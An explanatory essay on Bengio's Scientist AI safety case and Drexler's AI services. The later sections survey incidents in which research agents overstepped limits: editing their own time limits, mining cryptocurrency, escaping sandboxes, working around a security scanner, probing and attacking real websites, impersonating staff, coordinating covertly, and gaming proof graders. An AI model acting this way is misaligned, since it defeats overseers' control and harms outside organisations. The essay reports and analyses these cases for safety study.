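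In his 2015 report, Drexler wanted to control what each specialist knew, but in his 2019 report he held that a system could know a great deal about the world and still keep to its task. He gave the example of translation, where broad knowledge improves the results but the task is still only to translate. If the later view is right, STEM AI gives up useful knowledge for little gain in safety. However, emergent misalignment is some evidence against relying on task focus alone, since training models for one task changed how they behaved in others.

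The main objection to services is that a collection of them may amount to an agent. Suppose a laboratory connects four services: one proposes experiments, one predicts their results, one picks the most promising, and one orders supplies and runs the robots. The results go back to the first service, which proposes new experiments. None is an agent in a worrying sense on its own, but together they form one that could acquire instrumental goals. For example, if the service that picks experiments scores them by expected progress, the system may keep ordering equipment.

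Drexler replied that a system of many parts need not behave as though it were maximising a single goal, even if each part does. The parts have separate tasks, and people can limit the connections between them. He did not claim that this solved the problem, and he had warned in 2015 that people could build risky systems from safe components. The 2019 report lists ways AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

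The danger of connecting services depends on what the connections let them do. In mathematics, one service could propose conjectures, another could try to prove them and a checker could reject the failures. This cycle could run for years and only manipulate symbols, provided its computing budget was fixed from outside. In a laboratory, the same arrangement would buy chemicals and grow cultures. Requiring a person to approve each order would interrupt the cycle where it affects the world.

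## Could an AI explain the world without trying to change it?

STEM AI's safety would come from limiting what it learns. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, has instead proposed a Scientist AI that could learn about everything, including people, but whose training would give it no preferences about what happens. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build it. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that an AI with honesty built into it would also be safe.

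### Pure scientists and experimentalists

In *AI Scientists*, an early blog post, Bengio modeled his proposed AI on a theoretical physicist who never does experiments. Such an AI would read the scientific literature, including reports of other people's experiments, and propose theories that fit it. He contrasted these "pure scientists" with "experimentalists" and "executives", meaning AI systems that act in the world on their own. He suggested banning powerful systems that do so unless someone had proved them safe.

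The line between explaining the world and acting on it is different from the line between science and logistics. Bengio's pure scientist could theorize about how vaccines move through a region, but an AI that ran its own malaria experiments would be forbidden, even though it was studying biology.

The post described another neural network, which would learn from the theorist how to answer questions. Bengio called it the AI Agent, because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow its instructions. He considered the theorist the safest kind of AI and was more wary of the AI Agent. In the later designs, the network that answered questions became part of the Scientist AI, so he and his colleagues had to show that it could answer without steering anyone.

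### Theories and answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divided the system into a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories about what causes what. The inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They separated the two because describing how something works is often much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing well takes a large neural network. The theories can also generate simulated cases, so the inference machine could train on as many as its computers could handle.

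The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule, which multiplies how well a theory predicts the data by how probable it was beforehand. Simpler theories start out more probable, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. If one theory of how a malaria drug works takes 10 bits more than its rival, it starts out 1,024 times less probable. If the trial results are then 1,024 times more likely under the longer theory, the two theories become equally probable.

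Suppose the longer theory implies that the drug will damage the liver in 30% of patients with a certain gene, and the shorter theory implies that it will harm none of them. An AI that settles on one theory will answer either 30% or zero. The Scientist AI should average the two and answer 15%, which would give chemists a reason to investigate before anyone with that gene took the drug.

Bengio and his co-authors thought an AI needs intelligence, ways of acting, and goals to be a dangerous agent. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as pursuing intelligence while limiting the other two. The system outputs only a probability and keeps no memory between questions. For almost any question, the data and the starting probabilities allow only one correct number, so a hidden agent would have no choice of equally good answers to exploit. The exception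 is a question that assumes something impossible, which the system has to refuse because every answer would be equally good.

A theory might also fit the data while carrying a hidden goal, a worry that Bengio and his colleagues credited to Christiano. They answered that describing a goal takes extra bits. If it took only 10, and the theory otherwise made the same predictions as one without the goal, no amount of data would change their relative weights, and the theory with the goal would keep less than 0.1% of the weight. That is reassuring about any single theory of this kind, but there could be a great many of them, and their weights would add up.

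### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety case for one component of the design, the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability.

Before training, a program sorts every record in the data. It enters direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. For nearly everything else, it records only that a particular source said it at a particular time. For instance, a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes a record that the Society made this claim on its website in 2025. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as teaching the system the difference between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true".

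The Predictor then has to explain why the source made the claim. A companion program, the Explainer, generates possible reasons, which must always include that the claim is true. Suppose a leaflet says that a herb cures malaria, and the Predictor had given this a 20% chance. A leaflet from a careful clinic might be three times as likely to exist if the herb works as if it doesn't, which would raise the chance to 43%. If the herb's seller wrote the leaflet and would have done so whether or not the herb works, the chance stays at 20%. Fifty copies of the seller's leaflet would not change that, although they would make an ordinary language model more likely to output that the herb works.

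This sorting should also stop the system from picking up human goals. A language model learns to continue a text as its author would, even if the author is planning a fraud. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training an AI on text that mentions bad behaviour makes the AI more likely to behave that way. The Predictor only has to explain why someone wrote the text.

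The weak point is that the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "respectable sources say X". Outside mathematics and laboratory science, almost every record is a claim, so the Predictor would have few examples of plain facts of the kind people want to ask about. Bengio and colleagues expect this not to happen, because a single fact can explain claims by many people in many languages and has to agree with measurements, but they present this as a premise that experiments should test. They specify what the sorting program must do but do not supply one.

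### A forecast that makes itself true

The rest of the design depends on consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. This matters most when a forecast can influence whether it comes true.

Suppose pharmacies in one region have a 10% chance of running out of a malaria drug this month. If an official forecast puts the chance at 50% or higher, people hoard the drug and the chance rises to 98%. Afterwards, the developers penalise the forecast by its squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 otherwise.

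| What officials publish | Actual chance of a shortage | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | None |
| A forecast of 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| A forecast of 98% | 98% | 0.02 |

Both forecasts are accurate, because each comes true as often as predicted. But the alarming one's average penalty is less than a quarter of the other's, since a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If developers trained an AI to minimise this penalty, it could learn by trial and error to announce shortages, and so cause them, even though nobody gave it a goal about medicine.

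Under the proposed training, the Predictor learns from a fixed set of past records, and its score depends only on how close its answers come to the probabilities those records support. It must estimate how likely a shortage is if officials publish no forecast, a forecast of 10%, or a forecast of 98%. The right answers are 10%, 10% and 98%, respectively. Its score does not depend on what the officials later publish.

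The system still has to publish one number. The safety case requires a forecast that the Predictor would still give after taking its publication into account, and here both 10% and 98% qualify. Code outside the Predictor then chooses between them by a rule that people wrote and can inspect. If the rule is to prefer the forecast that makes harm less likely, the code publishes 10%. The published forecast still affects whether there is a shortage, but the rule, rather than a neural network, determines which forecast is published.

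The rule against rewarding effects also applies to the developers. If a company released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, it could end up with one that causes the shortages it predicts. The safety case forbids this selection and allows new outcomes into the data only as ordinary records for a later training run. Companies normally improve products by keeping whatever works best in use, so following this rule would be expensive.

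Bengio and his colleagues also gave a mathematical definition. Let σ be a way of exchanging possible futures that leaves the past alone and keeps every starting probability the same. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such exchange,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y when x is true. In their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves left or right one step at a time, and the published forecasts affect which way it goes. Exchanging left and right leaves the problem unchanged. A predictor that steered the marker towards 5 from both sides would break the rule, because the mirror image of that behaviour is steering towards −5. A predictor that steered it towards 0 would pass, since 0 is its own mirror image.

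The formal condition therefore protects only against steering that breaks a symmetry. A shortage and a well-stocked pharmacy are not symmetric outcomes, so in that example the protection probably comes from the simpler rule that training contains no reward for effects. Bengio and colleagues left exactly how the two are related for later work and acknowledged that the formal condition is hard to check by observing what a system does.

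### The guardrail

The Predictor sits inside ordinary code called the scaffold, which decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a particular harm H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer does not. It compares the two in log-odds. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The scaffold withholds the answer if

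log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

where α is a limit that the designers choose. If H is the drug shortage, the log-odds are −2.2 at a 10% chance and 3.9 at a 98% chance. Publishing the alarming forecast would raise them by 6.1, so any sensible α would block it. Publishing the 10% forecast would not raise them at all.

People have to decide what H is. The safety case suggests harms such as the system escaping human oversight, or one person or organisation gathering too many resources. It concedes that defining harm well enough to withstand a hard search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. But it argues that a rougher definition is enough here, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis depend on it.

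The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is true for a poison recipe but not for a diagnosis that a doctor needs tonight. Small risks can also accumulate. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, and these increases added together, its probability would rise from one in a million to about 2%. The designers would need to limit the total risk over the system's whole period of use as well as the risk from each answer.

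### The safety bound

A perfectly honest Predictor would give the guardrail good estimates. The remaining danger is that training accidentally produces one that reassures the guardrail when it should not. The central theorem limits the chance of this:

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ν_t(dangerous) | The chance that, after t steps of training, the Predictor is dangerous |
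| Dangerous | Running this Predictor behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers |
| A_safe | The largest total increase in risk that the designers will accept |
| R_shell | Among untrained predictors with random settings, the largest share that is dangerous at any one level of error |
| C_bad | The most that training can multiply the dangerous share at any level of error |

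The short proof sorts predictors into bands with roughly equal error. Within any band, at most a share R_shell is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it is at most R_shell times C_bad. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were a trillion, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

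The theorem rests on an assumption called no large enrichment, which says that C_bad is finite and that training never produces predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. Several further assumptions make the result reassuring:

- Sparsity: dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error, because H requires many coordinated mistakes.
- Consequence-invariant training: nothing in training selects predictors for their effects, so C_bad should be small.
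- Neutral inputs: nobody has rigged the data or the starting probabilities to make honest answers harmful.
- Guardrail adequacy: even a perfectly honest Predictor, running behind the guardrail, keeps the total risk within A_safe.

The argument for sparsity is that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In the safety case's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 healthy users, which happens only if the guardrail lets through 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given one of those mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, then 1 in 10^20,000 predictors makes all 10,000.

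An appendix gives a geometric version, which represents a predictor's errors as an arrow with d components, one for each question it could answer. If m of those questions matter for the harm and the arrow points in a random direction, they account on average for m/d of its squared length. With 10,000 such questions out of a trillion, that is one part in 100 million. A dangerous predictor would need far more of its error to fall on those questions.

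But one network's errors are not independent. A Predictor that had never learned to recognise gradual manipulation might wrongly approve nearly all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of such predictors could be much closer to 1% than to the tiny figure above. Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. They also recognise that the geometric argument weakens if harmful errors line up with the most common kinds of error. The theorem cannot establish whether they do, which is the main question.

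R_shell is also very hard to measure. It includes the dangerous share among random networks that happen to predict well, and a random network essentially never predicts well, so nobody could collect a sample. Readers who reject the assumption about enrichment can still use the weaker result that, with unlimited computing power, the Predictor's answers converge on the honest ones and the system becomes as safe as guardrail adequacy allows. This result gives no figure for a Predictor trained on a real computer.

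### Would it hide what it knew, or need goals to be useful?

One objection addressed in the safety case is that a system trained for accuracy might try to make the world more predictable, as Bostrom feared an oracle would. According to the safety case, training only adjusts the Predictor to fit fixed data. A version that would make the world more predictable fits last year's data no better, so training does not favour it. This is a strong reply, provided the developers follow the rule about choosing between versions.

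A harder objection concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it has worked out internally. A network might represent a danger internally and still give a reassuring answer. The Explainer helps because it has to write out the statements behind an answer, and the Predictor assigns each one a probability. Training penalizes explanations whose steps do not support their conclusions. But some internal knowledge may not be expressible in words, and according to the safety case, the problem is only partly solved. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Withholding could be as dangerous as lying if the missing knowledge was a reason to block an answer.

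The safety case also considers the objection that a competitive AI must actively search for information, run programs and adapt to what it finds. Gwern and Yudkowsky had each argued that discovery depends on such abilities. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can be capable without being goal-directed, and can predict how an agent will behave without being an agent itself. The scaffold or a person can do the searching, following explicit rules, and give the results to the Predictor as extra information.

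This answer works well for looking things up, but it moves agency out of the Predictor without showing that the whole system can do without agency. Under the safety case, a learned program that chooses which searches to run should count only improvements in the Predictor's accuracy as success, but it still chooses actions for their results. Database queries have harmless results, but the same rule applied to laboratory equipment would reward whatever actions produced the most useful data.

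*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on LessWrong, had already criticized the 2025 design. It argued that Bengio had not thought through what would follow if he succeeded, and that his system would fail in the same ways as an AI agent. It also raised doubts about whether the method would work and whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself.

The safety case partly answers the question about self-modelling. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the AI about an imaginary world in which its answers had no influence. That would avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, but in the drug example officials would not learn about the hoarding. The Predictor in the 2026 version has to model what happens when people read its answers. The objection about success is harder to answer, because an honest machine that could tell anyone how to do anything would give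 its users enormous power, even if it had no goals of its own.

### What happens when it has to choose experiments

Bengio's pure scientist did no experiments, but science needs them. The 2025 paper describes a cycle in which the system forms theories, proposes experiments to distinguish between them, and receives the results after people run the experiments.

There are too many possible experiments to list, so another neural network, the experiment generator, would propose them. For each proposal, the system would pick a theory it rates as plausible and simulate what the experiment would show if that theory were true. After many simulations, it could estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and the generator would learn to propose the more informative ones more often. Bengio and colleagues say this removes the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery.

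It does not remove the problem of monstrous experiments. The earlier example compared testing a drug on parasites in a dish, on infected mice or on people infected without their knowledge. A generator that proposed each test in proportion to the information it would yield would suggest infecting people 62% of the time. The guardrail has to block that proposal. The generator would then suggest the mouse test 95% of the time.

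*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why one Scientist AI should need another to vet its experiments if both are trustworthy. The example suggests that a system can be honest about what an experiment would reveal without judging whether anyone should do it. It could honestly estimate how much information infecting people would provide, and the experiment would still be an atrocity.

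The 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor, so it doesn't apply to the generator either. Training rewards the generator for the predicted results of experiments, so it does a form of consequentialist planning, although it plans with simulated results and takes no actions itself. Bengio and his co-authors saw that such a system might propose tampering with its own sources of information, so they propose excluding tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the imagined world. This requires a definition of tampering, which is easy to give for a number in a computer's memory but harder for a field study in which the researchers influence the people they are studying.

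When people run the experiments, the Scientist AI is an adviser, much like Karnofsky's tool. If a laboratory connected the generator directly to its robots, the combined system would be the kind of experimentalist Bengio had wanted to ban, even if the Predictor inside it remained disinterested.

The 2025 paper also mentions a version closer to domain restriction. Since most research concerns one field, people could use a more general Scientist AI to help train narrow systems for particular sciences. A narrow system might gain some of the general one's skill while knowing only about, say, proteins. It would combine STEM AI's ignorance with the Predictor's lack of goals, so if one protection failed, the other might still hold.

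### Misuse, honest mistakes and agents

The safety case covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon could ask honest questions and get honest answers, unless the guardrail recognised the harm. The theorem does not protect against misuse, and Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that laws and treaties would have to deal with some of it.

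The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, because it measures risk by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the data available. Suppose a malaria drug injures one patient in 10,000 and no record contains any evidence of it. An ideal Predictor would rate the drug safe, the guardrail would accept that rating, and the system would have behaved correctly by the theorem's standard.

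Agents built with the Predictor are also outside the guarantee. Someone could ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. This loop would pursue the goal even though the Predictor itself had no stake in it. If a separate AI proposed the actions and the Predictor only checked them, a capable proposer could still search for plans that the Predictor would wrongly approve. A rough definition of harm is most likely to fail under this kind of search. LawZero acknowledges that its argument does not by itself show that such systems are safe, and says it is now researching agentic extensions.

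### What anyone has built or tested

Neither the 2025 paper nor the safety case reports a test of a complete Scientist AI at any scale. The closest evidence comes from work on the mathematical methods the design would use. Researchers have trained neural networks to propose theories of cause and effect in roughly the right proportions, but only for short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than today's leading models. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried these methods at the scale of the most advanced AI.

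LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models. In one, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect, often with perfect accuracy, when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The experiment is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test whether training can produce a disinterested predictor.

The full design would be expensive to try because the Predictor cannot start from an ordinary language model, which has already learned to imitate people. In the short term, Bengio and his colleagues would adapt existing language models to serve as guardrails, though this would provide weaker assurances. They also suggest training an existing model further on the sorted data to see whether it becomes more honest and reasons better.

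One proposed test of the theorem itself is to train many predictors, group those with similar error, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search can miss a predictor that fails only on questions nobody thought to ask.

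## What have AI systems given research tasks done beyond their instructions?

Nobody has built a complete Scientist AI, but since 2024 companies have given research tasks to agents based on ordinary language models. Some of these agents have done things their developers never asked for or had explicitly forbidden. Sometimes nobody had told the agent about a limit, sometimes the agent ignored one, and sometimes the test it was taking was faulty. Several cases involve more than one of these causes.

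### Limits that nobody stated

In 2024, researchers at Sakana AI and two universities introduced the AI Scientist, a system that proposed machine-learning experiments, wrote the code, ran them and wrote papers about the results. It could run at most five experiments, with up to four retries after an error and two hours for each run, according to the settings in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). In the instructions for running experiments, printed in *The AI Scientist* (2024), the researchers told the language model how many runs it had and that it didn't need to use them all, but they didn't mention the time limit.

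The AI Scientist's developers noticed that it occasionally changed its own code to get more time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces two of these changes. In one, the AI Scientist lengthened its time limit. In the other, it made its experiment restart itself, which the experiment did repeatedly until it crashed. The developers had allowed the AI Scientist to edit the experiment code, and those edits could change the time limit. A limit enforced from a separate computer would have stopped the run despite the edits.

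In the next case, researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training an agent called ROME by trial and error to write and repair programs. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that early one morning, Alibaba's firewall flagged traffic from the training computers, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining (using processors to earn digital money). The researchers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the alarms continued, and when the researchers compared the times with their training records, the traffic matched episodes in which ROME was running code.

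ROME used some of the project's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba. It had not been instructed to do either, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) classes both as actions outside the agent's declared scope. The researchers had assumed that a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, would contain ROME.

Agents have also overstepped while looking up information. In June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public medicine statistics entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI said the model had trouble finding the information and then acted without permission, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

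The AI oversight laboratory Transluce found similar behaviour by examining thousands of requests to a public web-security service. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes agents looking for a photograph from a university library or some education data. When ordinary requests failed, they tested the websites for security weaknesses, apparently without success. The known limits in these cases were the websites' own barriers, which the agents tried to get past.

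In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave AI agents an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and grading records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test address.

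Some of the agents impersonated Epoch AI's employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to break in, but the order never to stop left them no acceptable way to report that the answers did not exist.

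### Limits that agents ignored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer breach of instructions. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved one of Erdős's conjectures. It then tried the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network.

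OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result.

OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six successive records cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak was harmless as far as anyone knows, but a dangerous discovery would have spread just as quickly.

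In another task, the same model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately and tried to get those solutions from the grading system. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then worked around the scanner and reported this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI paused its internal use of the model because of incidents like these.

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a forbidden result. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, including a command that would have stopped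 every program the model had permission to stop if the command had not timed out.

Other OpenAI agents had broken a simpler rule that summer. Independent investigators found about 18,000 posts by the agents on an old German-language wiki, which they describe in Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Their best guess is that the agents were given a timed lookup task and allowed to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to post anyway, and shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The investigators could not see the reasoning behind the posts. Reuters later reported that agents had used ten more websites in a similar way, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

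Agents have broken stated rules in mathematics too. In the newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) summarises an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. Every agent was warned that its proofs had to be genuine and that bypassing the checks would earn no credit. The agents could exchange messages and read every accepted solution in a shared library.

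A group of AI agents solved 37 problems properly in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it get credit without a real proof. The library published its submission, other agents copied the trick, and over the next 27 minutes the group got credit for the remaining 34 problems this way.

Nine of the agents used the trick without hesitation, and five gave in after hesitating. Another 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 (37%) cheated. Some of those that gave in had seen false proofs accepted and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others had lost problems they were honestly working on, because each problem left the pool as soon as any agent got credit for it. The protesters filed bug reports, but nobody was monitoring them, and the agents had no way to remove a false proof from the library.

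People who read only the final score in this experiment would have believed the agents had solved every problem. The software around the proof checker has to be sound too, but the experiment doesn't weaken the case for machine-checked proofs.

### Tests with faults of their own

In cyber tests, testers ask a model to break into practice computers, so a small mistake by the testers can turn a permitted attack into a real one. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes such a mistake at Irregular, a company that runs these tests. Irregular had accidentally connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and the name of a fictional target matched a real website. The model broke into the real website. As far as it could tell, it may have been doing exactly what the testers had asked.

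During a test in January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, making the target unreachable. ITPro reports that this made the task impossible and that the test turned out to have internet access. Anthropic counted this as its fourth incident of an agent reaching real systems.

The best-known incident of 2026 involved a faulty test and deliberate cheating. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

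Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept it. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the scorer worked. This is somewhat uncertain because 7% of the transcripts they examined were not genuine.

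The agents exchanged messages through a software repository that they had permission to use for downloads. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* says it is unclear whether the agents or the test set-up was at fault.

### Were the agents gathering resources?

According to the argument about the Riemann hypothesis, an agent will keep acquiring things for as long as they raise its chance of success. Few of these cases fit that description closely.

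| Case | What the agents gained or sought | Whether it helped with the task | A simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | More running time | Yes | Programmers often raise a time limit that stops their code |
| ROME | Cryptocurrency and an outside connection | Not in any known way | Trial and error during training |
| OpenAI's speedrun model | A way to post publicly | Only by completing the contest's instructions | It followed one of two conflicting instructions |
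| DeepMind's mathematical agents | Credit for problems they had not solved | It raised their score but proved nothing | Training had rewarded high scores |
| OpenAI's medicine-statistics model | Non-public files | Possibly | Training had rewarded finding the answer |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Access to another company's systems | It could have helped them pass the test | Training had rewarded passing tests |

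The AI Scientist is a fairly good match, since more time would help with almost any experiment. But it tried to get more time for one run, not more computers, and a system planning carefully would not have made its experiment restart forever.

ROME's mining is the weakest evidence for the argument that an AI would seize computing power to pursue its goals, even though it resembles that scenario most closely. The mining took processors away from ROME's training, and the agent had no known use for the money. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training, but an instrumental goal has to help with another goal, and the same passage says that the tasks did not require these actions. The mining may have served no goal, since a system trained by trial and error will sometimes try things that don't help with anything.

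One of the incidents OpenAI rated as minor is closer to the prediction. When a computing resource disappeared, the long-running model started exploring the same user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI saw no good reason for this, though an agent that had lost a resource might well look for a replacement.

In most of the remaining cases, the agent was trying to get a pass mark or an answer. Training can produce this habit without giving the agent any long-term goal. Suppose a model in training tries to cheat in 5% of its attempts, and cheating works 80% of the time.

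| Task | Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Share of successful attempts that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 4% |
| Hard | 2% | 68% |
| Impossible | 0% | 100% |

If training strengthens whatever behavior led to success, this model will learn mostly to cheat from hard tasks and only to cheat from impossible ones. This is one reason a fault that makes a task impossible is more serious than a wasted test.

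Some evidence suggests that AI agents often cheat on long tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, says agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The summary attributes this to training that rewards outcomes instead of honest effort.

A trained habit and a deliberate search for resources can lead to the same action, so a single incident rarely shows which was responsible. A habit is most likely to appear where similar tricks worked in training, while an agent that reasons about what would help could also seek resources it had never used before, even in unfamiliar situations. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to see how the developer trained the model. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour, according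 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues asked to write research papers stopped early, with money left over. Their goal was hard to measure, and they had no grader they could satisfy with a trick. Current agents may be most persistent when a task has a definite pass mark, which would explain why they could persist too long in a contest and give up too soon in open-ended research.

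### Science, software and cyber tasks

DeepMind's agents and those of Trajectory Labs both had tasks connected with mathematics, but their access mattered more than the subject they were working on. DeepMind's agents filled a shared library with false proofs, which affected only the experiment. Trajectory Labs' agents had access to the internet, and an unrelated organisation had to defend its website against them.

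Machine-learning experiments are computer programs, so The AI Scientist and OpenAI's speedrun model had much the same tools as a programming agent, including the ability to edit files and run code. Calling their work science did not remove any of the means by which ROME had overstepped its instructions. Agents that look up medical statistics need fewer tools, but they still need to use other people's websites.

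Cyber tasks carry an additional risk because the agent has to attack something to succeed. Whether the attack is a good result or a crime depends only on the target, and at Irregular a coincidence of names was enough to confuse the two. Science tasks never require breaking into a computer, so a monitor can treat any attempt as a warning sign without understanding the research. This makes such overstepping easier to detect in science than in cyber testing.

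None of the agents in these cases was running a physical laboratory. In a laboratory, lengthening a time limit might mean heating a chemical for several more hours, which nobody could undo by restoring a file. But a laboratory robot usually has fewer options than a program with internet access, so the computer cases are a poor guide to how often AI systems would go beyond their instructions in a laboratory.

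### Why the number of incidents is not a rate

Mint reports that by May 2026, METR's database had 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Nobody knows how many runs these incidents came from, so the rate can't be calculated. If investigators knew of 5 incidents in 1,000 mathematical runs and 50 in 100,000 cyber testing runs, mathematics would have fewer incidents but ten times the rate (0.5% versus 0.05%).

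The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly companies search for them. By September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents might have bypassed their security or otherwise harmed their services. It was still reviewing its records, according to a notice that the blogger thezvi quotes in *What Also Happened*. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000, but its AI search missed the transcripts containing a fourth. The rate could also be much higher among agents with internet access, because most agents can't reach an outside system if their sandbox works.

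The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published results from its 122 runs of one cyber challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, or 8%, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to MINT Research. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. The 8% is therefore an average over very different models on one challenge, and applying it to other tasks would be a mistake.

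In DeepMind's experiment, 14 of 100 agents cheated, but they copied the trick from each other, so the experiment is closer to one observation of a group than to 100 separate observations. If the first agent had missed the flaw, perhaps none of them would have cheated, and if it had found the flaw sooner, more might have.

### A controlled test of authorisation

The most thorough controlled measurement comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had gone beyond what someone asked. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting on the forum from the user's account would exceed that instruction.

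The agents could complete every task without overstepping, but nothing stopped them from overstepping. A simulated user answered any questions the agents asked. Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another language model judged the results. A person who checked 100 of its judgements about overstepping agreed with 97.

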